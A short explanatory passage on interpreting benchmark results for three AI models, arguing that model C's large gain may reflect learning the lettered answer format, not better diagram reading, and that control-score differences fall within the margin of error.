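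Model C's control score was as flat as model A's, but the likely explanation is different. Before training, model C scored no better than guessing on the benchmark, although it could already answer 54% of the control questions. It probably couldn't handle the lettered format until it was fine-tuned. Its 48-point gain, the largest of the three, could have occurred without any improvement in its ability to read diagrams.

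After training, the control scores are 53, 57 and 55. With 1,000 questions, a four-point difference between two models is within the margin of error if their errors are independent. The designers can therefore report that model B improved, but they can't yet say which of the three models reads diagrams best.
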